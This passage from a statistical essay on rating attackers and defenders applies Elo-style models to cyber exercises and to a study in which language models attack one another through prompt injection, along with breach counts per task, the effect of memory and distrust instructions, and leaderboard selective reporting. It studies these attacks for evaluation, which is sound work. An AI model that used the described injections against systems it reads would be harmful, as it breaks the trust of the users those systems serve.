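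A missing pairing makes the error larger and harder to see. If B never plays Y, the model can match the other three win rates exactly, so the results show no sign of the error. B's odds against X are one-sixteenth of A's. The model applies the same ratio against Y and gives B a 1.5% chance of beating Y, when the true chance is 80%.

### When the results can reveal a bad fit

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measure misfit by comparing each pair's average result with the difference between the two fitted ratings. They prove that this measure is always zero if the match graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. The number of independent checks is

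pairings played − (participants − 1)

The smallest loop in a chess tournament has three players. When attackers meet only defenders, the smallest loop has two attackers and two defenders, with each attacker having met both defenders. The example above was a loop of this kind, so it had one check until we removed a pairing. A star, such as the 2026 CCDC western regional, has no checks. Six attackers and six defenders in a ring have one check, while three attackers and four defenders have six if every attacker meets every defender.

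Each check also needs many matches. Suppose the odds ratio between two defenders is four times as large for one attacker as for another. Even if each side wins about half the matches, an organiser would need about 65 matches in each of the four pairings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most exercises will therefore have to assume additivity without testing it.

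The model still produces ratings when additivity fails. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that these ratings are the closest additive approximation to the true chances. It adds that with win-or-loss results, even a complete and balanced schedule doesn't guarantee that the ratings recover each participant's average log-odds. For example, suppose attacker A beats one team 50% of the time and another 98% of the time, while attacker B beats each of them 80% of the time. A has the higher average log-odds (1.95 to 1.39), but B wins more matches and gets the higher rating.

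Additivity can fail even when the players have a clear order of strength. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give an example with three players. The first wins slightly more than half its games against each of the others, and the second nearly always beats the third. The second player then scores more points overall, and Elo ranks it above the first. Two attackers that face the same defenders equally often can't be misordered this way, because the one with a better chance against every defender will also win more matches on average.

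### A test on AI attackers and AI defenders

The best available data for checking additivity come from Security Arena, a test described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026). The defender is a language model, rather than a human, doing an office task such as reviewing a document. The attacker is another model, which controls part of the text the defender reads and tries to make the defender break a rule of the task. This is a prompt injection attack rather than a network intrusion. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the replies to earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each time.

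In April 2026 the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination. Each pairing played five matches on each of 21 tasks. The table shows how many of each pairing's 105 matches the attacker won.

| Attacker | Against Opus | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini | 7 | 7 | 24 |

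When Opus attacked, the odds of a breach were 22 to 83 with Gemini defending and 15 to 90 with Opus defending, so Gemini's defense had 1.6 times the odds of being breached. When Gemini attacked, the ratio was 4.1. Under the two-pool model, these two ratios should differ only by chance.

To see whether luck could explain the gap, we compare the logarithms of the two ratios, which are 0.46 and 1.42. They differ by 0.96, and the standard error of that difference is 0.59, the square root of the sum of one over each of the eight counts of wins and losses. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 2, so even with 420 matches in these four pairings, we can't tell whether the model is wrong.

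A fit to all nine pairings gives a similar answer. It has four independent checks, and if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one about 16% of the time. All three attackers did better against their own model than the fit predicts, winning 46 matches in total instead of about 36. Models may be good at finding their own weaknesses, but some pattern will often appear by chance among nine numbers, so this explanation would need testing on new matches.

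### Opposite weaknesses on different tasks

The individual tasks give much clearer evidence. After seeing large gaps in the first results, Jain and colleagues ran more matches on several tasks, with each of the three models attacking each defender 20 times. These tasks included protecting a secret belonging to an earlier user and ignoring false claims of authority in a document the defender was reviewing.

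| Task | Breaches of Opus | Breaches of GPT-5.4 | Breaches of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Ignoring false authority | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus was by far the weakest defender on the first task, and Gemini was by far the weakest on the second. The pattern held in July, when the researchers retested both tasks with Opus as the only attacker. Opus breached the Opus defender 38 times in 60 on the first task and never on the second. It breached the Gemini defender 12 times on the first task and 47 times on the second. The researchers chose these tasks for their large gaps, so the other tasks probably differ less.

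If we weight the two tasks equally, Opus and Gemini look almost identical, with 30 and 29 breaches in 120 matches. The next table treats the three attackers as one average attacker and shows how the ratings of Opus and Gemini would change with the mix of tasks.

| Share of matches on the secret task | Opus breached | Gemini breached | Higher-rated defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5% | Gemini, by 511 points |
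| 75% | 38% | 15% | Gemini, by 218 points |
| 50% | 25% | 24% | Gemini, by 8 points |
| 25% | 13% | 34% | Opus, by 221 points |
| 0% | 0% | 43% | Opus, with no finite gap |

The organiser's choice of tasks decides which model ranks higher. More matches with the same mix of tasks would make the rating more precise but wouldn't show that the ranking depends on the mix. Human teams may have similarly uneven skills, so an exercise built around stolen passwords could rank them differently from one built around unpatched servers.

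Attacks that work against one defender may also fail against another. The researchers replayed the attacks from 62 successful matches without letting the attacker adapt. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the original defender but in 12% against the other two.

### Strength also depends on the rules

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier attempts in the same match. Attackers won 31 of 54 matches (57.4%) when the defender started each attempt afresh and 17 of 54 (31.5%) when it remembered. The models and the attacker's instructions stayed the same, so the change in rules alone was equivalent to a gain of about 187 Elo points for the defenders.

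Memory helped more on some tasks than on others, so a single term for memory would not capture its effect. On a task to list action items from a meeting, memory cut breaches from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Breaches fell only from 13 to 11 on the secret-keeping task and stayed at 5 on the false-authority task.

Instructions had a similarly uneven effect. Across six tasks, telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document reduced breaches from 110 to 70 in 270 matches. That would raise the defenders' average rating by about 117 points. But on the secret-keeping task, attackers won 18 of 45 matches both with and without the instruction. A reader who saw only the higher rating might wrongly conclude that the defenders had become better at keeping secrets.

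The results also depend on how many attempts attackers get. Attackers had won only 3 of the original 945 matches after one attempt, compared with 108 after fifteen. After three attempts, they had 12 breaches against Opus and 7 against GPT-5.4, but after fifteen they had 25 and 30. Luck could explain the difference at either point, so neither set of totals reliably ranks the two models.

A defender's record can also reflect the system it protects. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which describes a platform for testing attacks on chatbots and defences against them, reports a defence that blocked nothing in 30 rounds but still had a perfect record because the chatbot behind it refused every attack itself. In a cyber exercise, the network term described earlier can help separate the defender's effect from the network's.

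### Giving each participant more numbers

One remedy is to extend the rating with numbers that describe style. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed multidimensional Elo, which in its simplest form gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

The last two terms can represent a cycle. The researchers tried the method on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Ordinary Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, giving the value-network version only a 41% chance against the policy-network version. Multidimensional Elo gave it 72% and picked the right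 favourite in all three.

With separate pools, one extra number per participant is enough for a simple version:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_i − d_j + s_i t_j

Here s_i describes the attacker's style and t_j describes how vulnerable the defender is to that style. In the earlier example with password theft and unpatched software, the model gives the correct 80% and 20% chances with all four ratings equal if s is 1 for A and −1 for B, and t is 1.39 for X and −1.39 for Y.

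This flexibility requires more data. With 4 attackers and 5 defenders, the two-pool model has 8 numbers to estimate and the extended version has 14. If each attacker plays each defender once, there are only 20 wins and losses from which to estimate those 14 numbers. With two attackers and two defenders, the extended model can fit any four win rates exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

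Okahara and colleagues reduce this problem with a prior that pulls most departures from additivity towards zero but lets a few large ones remain. It worked well in simulations, and they also applied it to two sets of animal dominance contests. In an exercise with 20 matches, there would probably still be too little data to move the estimated departures far from what the prior assumes.

Multidimensional Elo describes each participant with several numbers, so it doesn't provide a ranking on its own (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022, *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*). To rank participants, an organiser would still have to decide which opponents matter most.

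### Rating each task separately

Separate ratings for each task are easier to understand. They would show that Gemini was 511 points better than Opus at protecting the secret and much worse at ignoring false authority. But splitting the matches evenly between 21 tasks makes each standard error about 4.6 times as large. For nine combinations of task and defender in Security Arena, the 95% interval for the breach rate averaged 57 percentage points in width with 5 matches and 18 points with 60.

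Most organisers could not find 60 human teams for each kind of attack. They could instead choose two or three broad categories before the event, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Ratings for narrower categories would mostly reflect luck, and many would be infinite without a prior.

Another option is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the participants. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) includes this approach in its review of alternatives to Elo. Voting needs no common scale across tasks, but it ignores how far apart the participants are on each task. GPT-5.4 came second on both tasks in the table of breaches above. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, all three models tie with two points each. Yet attackers breached GPT-5.4 only 7 times in 120 matches, compared with about 30 for each of the others.

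### Ratings based on game theory

Ordinary ratings also depend on which opponents take part. Suppose the exercise with password theft and unpatched software has three teams like X and one like Y. A now wins 65% of its matches and B wins 35%, so A's fitted rating is 215 Elo points higher than B's. With one team like X and three like Y, B leads by 215 points, even though neither attacker has changed.

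This matters more if developers train attackers to raise their ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding models designed to top an Elo ranking. The new models increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common in the test questions. Attackers trained against a group of similar defenders could specialise in the same way.

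Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent duplicate opponents from affecting the ratings. The method uses a game in which one player picks an attacker and the other picks a defender, each with whatever probabilities they choose. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own probabilities. Each attacker's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix of defenders, and defenders are rated the same way. In the example, the defending player uses teams like X half the time and teams like Y the other half, no matter how many of each there are, so A and B get equal ratings.

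The Security Arena table shows a drawback of this method. The equilibrium there is Opus attacking Opus. No other attacker won more than 15 matches against Opus, and no other defender held Opus to fewer than 15 wins. The method therefore rates each attacker and defender only on its results against Opus. It ignores the other four pairings, including Gemini's 24 wins against itself.

The result is also fragile. If Opus had beaten GPT-5.4 14 times instead of 16, GPT-5.4 would have become the equilibrium defender. The GPT-5.4 and Gemini attackers would then have tied with 7 wins each, whereas Gemini leads 7 to 3 in the ratings from the actual results. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the data can make the equilibrium jump, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the method may base participants' ratings on only a few tasks even when many are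 available.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to three or more players, who might choose the attacker, the defender and the network. A participant's deviation rating is how much its side would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium. The rating is never above zero, because nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium. With only attackers and defenders, deviation ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant, so the two methods rank everyone in the same order.

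Marris and colleagues applied the method to 18 tasks from the benchmark LiveBench. Four models tied for first place, each strong on a different task, such as generating code or summarising. Ranking these specialists equally avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but it doesn't help an organiser who needs to pick one.

The method also needs a result for every combination. Marris and colleagues couldn't use Chatbot Arena's votes because each question had answers from only two models. An exercise with 4 attackers, 5 defenders and 3 networks has 60 combinations, and each would need several matches to give a useful win rate. Liu and Gemp's group got a full set of results by having a language model judge the answers, but organisers can't do the same for matches against people.

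### The case for a single number

The two-pool model fit the Security Arena results fairly well with five numbers. Its predicted breach rates were within about five percentage points of the actual rate in all nine pairings. The typical error was 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 points if we predict the overall average of 11.4% for every pairing.

The one-number model did worse on pairings left out of the fit. When fitted without Gemini's attacks on itself, the model used the other eight pairings to predict about 10 wins in 105, but Gemini won 24. When fitted without Opus's attacks on Gemini, it predicted about 35 wins, but Opus won 22. These misses of around 13 percentage points are partly due to luck, but they show why a rating is better at summarizing past matches than at predicting results against new opponents.

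When there are enough matches, it is good practice to test the model on held-out data. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* fitted the Bradley–Terry model to part of its data and found that it predicted the rest no worse than each pair's raw win rate did. Simplicity is a further advantage in small exercises, as Tang and colleagues found when they compared Elo with more flexible systems.

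Additivity may also hold better among similar participants. In a Security Arena competition, all the defenders used the same language model, with different instructions and software around it. Attackers breached the standard defender most often on nearly the same tasks as they did the other 20, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Human teams with similar training and tools might also share weaknesses, but no comparable data exist for them.

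Organisers can therefore publish a single rating to summarise results under stated rules and a stated mix of opponents and tasks, but they should include the win counts for each pairing and each broad kind of attack. Readers who expect a different mix can then reweight the results, and anyone choosing a defender to protect secrets can see that Opus and Gemini are not interchangeable.

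## When does a rating say more than a success rate?

A rating is more informative than a success rate when attackers have faced different defenders. If every attacker meets every defender equally often, the two measures rank the attackers in the same order, and organisers can publish the success rate, which is simpler.

### When win totals are enough

Suppose attacker i plays n_ij matches against defender j. Under the two-pool model, the logarithm of the likelihood is

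Σ_i W_i a_i − Σ_j L_j d_j − Σ_ij n_ij ln(1 + exp(a_i − d_j))

where W_i is attacker i's total number of wins and L_j is defender j's total number of losses. The results of individual pairings don't appear in the formula. Once the organiser has fixed the schedule, the totals alone determine the ratings.

When attackers play the same opponents equally often, beating a strong team raises a rating no more than beating a weak one. Suppose attackers A and B each play strong team X ten times and weak team Y ten times. A wins 3 matches against X and 9 against Y, while B wins 5 against X and 7 against Y. Both have 12 wins, so they get the same rating.

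Hamilton and colleagues reproduce a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber that if players' win totals contain all the information about their strength, the Bradley–Terry formula must follow. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results leaves each player's total unchanged. Both sets of results must therefore be equally probable, which leads to the formula. An analyst who wants some wins to count for more than others on the same schedule needs a different model.

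To see why the order matches the success rates, we can use the equations that Peng and colleagues give for the two-pool fit, which set each participant's expected wins equal to its actual wins. If every attacker plays every defender n times, then

W_i = n × Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(d_j − a_i))

All attackers face the same defenders, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of a_i for each of them. An attacker with more wins must therefore have a higher rating. A normal prior with the same centre and spread for every attacker doesn't change the order, because it only adds a_i/s², which also rises with a_i, to the right-hand side.

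On an even schedule, the success rate also has the advantage of measuring how an attacker did against the defenders it faced, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Fang and colleagues describe win counting as a robust alternative to the model, but say it ignores indirect comparisons. Those comparisons matter when the schedule is uneven.

### A reversal in 40 matches

Suppose attacker A plays only team X, attacker B plays only team Y, and attacker C plays both. The fit gives these ratings, with C's rating set to zero.

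| Attacker | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Success rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | None played | 60% | +218 |
| B | None played | 8 of 10 | 80% | +94 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 50% | 0 |

B has the higher success rate, but A has the higher rating. C's odds of winning were 3 to 7 against X and 7 to 3 against Y, so the fit puts X above Y by 2 × ln(7/3), or 1.69 units. A's lead over B is then

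ln(6/4) − ln(8/2) + 1.69 = 0.71

which is 124 Elo points.

The comparison between A and B depends on all four pairings, so their variances add. Each pairing contributes 1/(n × p(1 − p)), for a total of 1.99 and a standard error of 245 points. The 95% interval runs from A trailing by 357 points to A leading by 605. If every gap was equally plausible before the exercise, there is about a 69% chance that A is stronger.

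The success rates are no more reliable. Ranking B first because 80% is more than 60% assumes that X and Y are equally strong, but C's results suggest that X is 294 points stronger than Y, with a standard error of 170.

A prior partly undoes the correction, because it assumes that teams are fairly similar. With a prior spread of one unit (174 points) in each pool, A's lead falls from 124 points to 22. With half that spread, B moves back ahead. An analyst who publishes this ranking should therefore publish the prior with it.

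Having A and B both play each team ten times would have avoided most of the problem and still used 40 matches. For attackers and teams of the strengths fitted here, the standard error would have been about 129 points. The success rates would have been enough to rank A and B without a model.

### What to report

Organisers should publish the full table of wins and matches for each pairing. Readers can then see who faced whom, fit the ratings themselves and try other priors. A list of ratings alone would not show that A and B shared no opponents.

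An attacker's predicted chance of beating a named defender is easier to understand than its rating. The next table gives these chances for the 40-match example, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the success rate we would expect if each attacker played both teams equally often.

| Attacker | Chance against X | Chance against Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (30–84%) | 89% (45–99%) | 75% |
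| B | 42% (6–90%) | 80% (46–95%) | 61% |
| C | 30% (10–62%) | 70% (38–90%) | 50% |

The interval for B against X covers nearly every possibility, because B never played X.

The published intervals should also cover rating differences, since readers will want to compare attackers. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows how to turn such intervals into a range of possible ranks. One attacker is clearly better than another if the whole interval for their difference favours it. An attacker's best possible rank is one plus the number of attackers clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of attackers minus the number clearly worse. In the example, the interval for every pair of attackers includes zero, so each of the three could be first, second or third.

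*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same idea to certify that a model is in the top k, but only if its worst possible rank is k or better. The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once. Six attackers form 15 pairs, and a simple correction for 15 comparisons makes each interval about 50% wider.

With so few matches, every attacker may have the same range of possible ranks. Each attacker's chance of being the best is then more informative. To estimate it, an analyst can draw many sets of ratings from the fitted model, allowing for the ratings' errors, and count how often each attacker comes first. In the example, A comes first in about 68% of draws, B in 30% and C in under 3%.

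Finally, the analyst should refit the ratings with individual matches left out. Removing one of B's two losses cuts A's lead from 124 points to 4. If B had won that match instead, B would be 17 points ahead. The organisers should check the logs of B's losses, in case a crashed server or broken tool caused either one. Leaving out whole participants shows that the comparison also depends on X, Y and C, because A has no matches without X, B has none without Y, and nothing connects A to B without C.

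### Intervals and uneven sampling on chatbot leaderboards

Several of these problems have already come up in chatbot leaderboards, which have far more data. One standard way to estimate confidence intervals for ratings is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws matches at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings each time. LMSYS tried it for Chatbot Arena but chose another method, whose intervals were narrower in large samples.

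The bootstrap works badly in a small exercise. If we resample the ten matches in each pairing of the 40-match example, there is an 11% chance of drawing only B's wins, which puts B infinitely far ahead of A. About 6% of resamples put A infinitely far ahead instead. Both chances are above 2.5%, so the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the gap has no limit in either direction. Intervals from a model with a stated prior are more useful here.

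Leaderboards also show some models much more often than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million comparisons. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Extra matches make a rating more precise but don't raise it on average if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. LMSYS also corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each vote by one divided by the chance of drawing that pair of models.

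Weighting is less useful when there are only a dozen matches, because one heavily weighted result could decide the ranking. It also can't supply results for a pair that never met. Exercise organisers should even out the schedule instead.

More matches can also help developers improve their models. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different mixtures of data. On a test built from Chatbot Arena questions, the version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The versions' scores on a general knowledge test hardly differed. Arena objected that the test was a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The risk of tuning to the test may be greater in a cyber exercise that reuses its network, because a developer with logs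 from earlier matches could prepare an attacker for those particular machines.

### Publishing only the best result

The audit's most serious finding was that Chatbot Arena let companies privately test several unreleased models under false names and publish a score for only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model Meta then made public took second place.

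Choosing the best score from several versions of a model produces a rating that is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That is correct, but a company exploits this chance variation when it publishes only the better score.

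The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard.

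Arena's estimate is plausible for models of equal strength. With 3,000 votes split evenly, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high on average. An error that size could still decide first place when the top two models are only a few points apart.

The bias grows with the standard error, so it would be much larger in an exercise. Suppose a company privately tests five equally strong attackers, each in ten matches with even odds, and publishes only the best result. The published attacker would win 6.8 of its ten matches on average and look about 130 points stronger than it is.

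Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since September 2025 the site has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model collects enough new votes after release. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions privately. Arena can easily collect new votes, but an exercise would need more human teams. Its organisers should instead require each company to name its attacker before the event, and should publish every result.

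Even if nobody hides anything, the top-rated attacker has probably been lucky. Among six equally strong attackers with ten even matches each, the highest estimate would be about 140 Elo points too high on average. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals that account for selecting the highest estimate, and applies them to round-robin tournaments with draws.

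### Rankings that depend on a few results

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed it. Both votes were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench, which used carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more stable, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

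These removals are the most damaging ones the researchers could find, not random losses of data. A lead that two votes can overturn is far smaller than the usual error from chance, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were effectively tied. Intervals for the rating differences would show the same tie.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tests how well intervals protect against rankings that depend on a few results. It compares how many results must change for one model to overtake the model just above it with how many must change to also separate the two models' 95% intervals. Separating the intervals required about 13 times as many changes on average. In some rankings, changing fewer than 1% of the results was still enough to do both, so separated intervals give substantial but incomplete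 protection.

The study's smallest data set, 278 matches among ten leading tennis players, is the closest to a cyber exercise. Reversing three results changed which player ranked first. Removing the most influential player, who took part in 24% of the matches, moved two of the others by up to two places in the ranking.

An exercise with 40 matches will nearly always fail such a test, as the example with A and B did when one result changed. The test is therefore more useful for finding the results that affect the ranking most than for deciding whether a small ranking is reliable. Organisers can examine a few matches by hand, which Arena can't do with millions of votes.

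### "Above the median human team"

If a company claims that its AI attacker is "above the median human team", and the human teams are defenders, the claim means only that the attacker would beat the median team more than half the time under that exercise's rules. Showing even that can take many matches. An attacker that wins 6 of 10 matches against the median team has a 95% interval of 30–84% for its chance of winning, so it may well be the weaker side.

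A claim about an AI agent's skill at attacking requires a comparison with human attackers. The agent and the humans should face the same defenders on the same networks, with the same time limit and starting information. An event like Standoff 17 could provide this comparison if the agent entered as an attacker and faced the same defenders as the human-led teams. If every attacker met every defender equally often, success rates would be enough to compare the agent with the median team.

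The claim also depends on which people took part. Suppose nine human attacking teams come at random from a larger population whose strengths have a standard deviation of 174 Elo points. Their median would typically differ from the population's median by about 70 points, even if we knew each team's strength exactly. If the nine are student teams, the result gives no direct evidence about professionals.

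Claude's tenth place in the 2025 western qualifier, for example, was above the median, but only among student teams and only at defending.

### "Up 200 points since last year"

Suppose a company's attacker had a rating of 1500 last year and its successor has 1700 this year. If the organisers set the average defender to 1500 in both years, the 200-point gain could mean that the attacker improved or that weaker teams took part. To tell which, the organisers need a participant that competes unchanged in both events, such as last year's attacker.

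The link also has to be tested under this year's conditions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose relative strengths depended on the task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task but 20% on the second. The first half of the simulation used mostly the first kind and the second half mostly the second. When the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed, because that model's old results no longer reflected the tasks in use. If the organisers build a new network and don't run last year's attackers on it, those attackers' old results have the same problem.

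The most direct test is to run the old and new attackers this year against the same teams, with half the teams facing the old one first. If the new attacker is truly 200 points stronger, then against defenders midway between the two, the old attacker would win 36% of its matches and the new one 64%. Each attacker would need about 50 matches to give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With only six matches each, an estimated gain of 200 points could easily be due to chance.

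A claim that human defenders have improved by 200 points from one year to the next requires an unchanged AI attacker that faces the defenders of both years. If different teams take part each year, the result reflects changes in who entered as well as any learning. To claim that particular teams improved, the organisers would have to invite those teams back and use a network where remembering last year's attacks is little help.

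Changes in scoring can also look like progress. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new source, added two terms to its model to correct for biases in those votes, and warned that some scores would shift slightly. In October it changed how it measures AI agents' mistakes on the command line, and many models' scores moved. Arena logs these changes publicly and recalculates some older scores. Exercise organisers who record how far each attack got and when can likewise apply this year's definition of a win to last year's matches.
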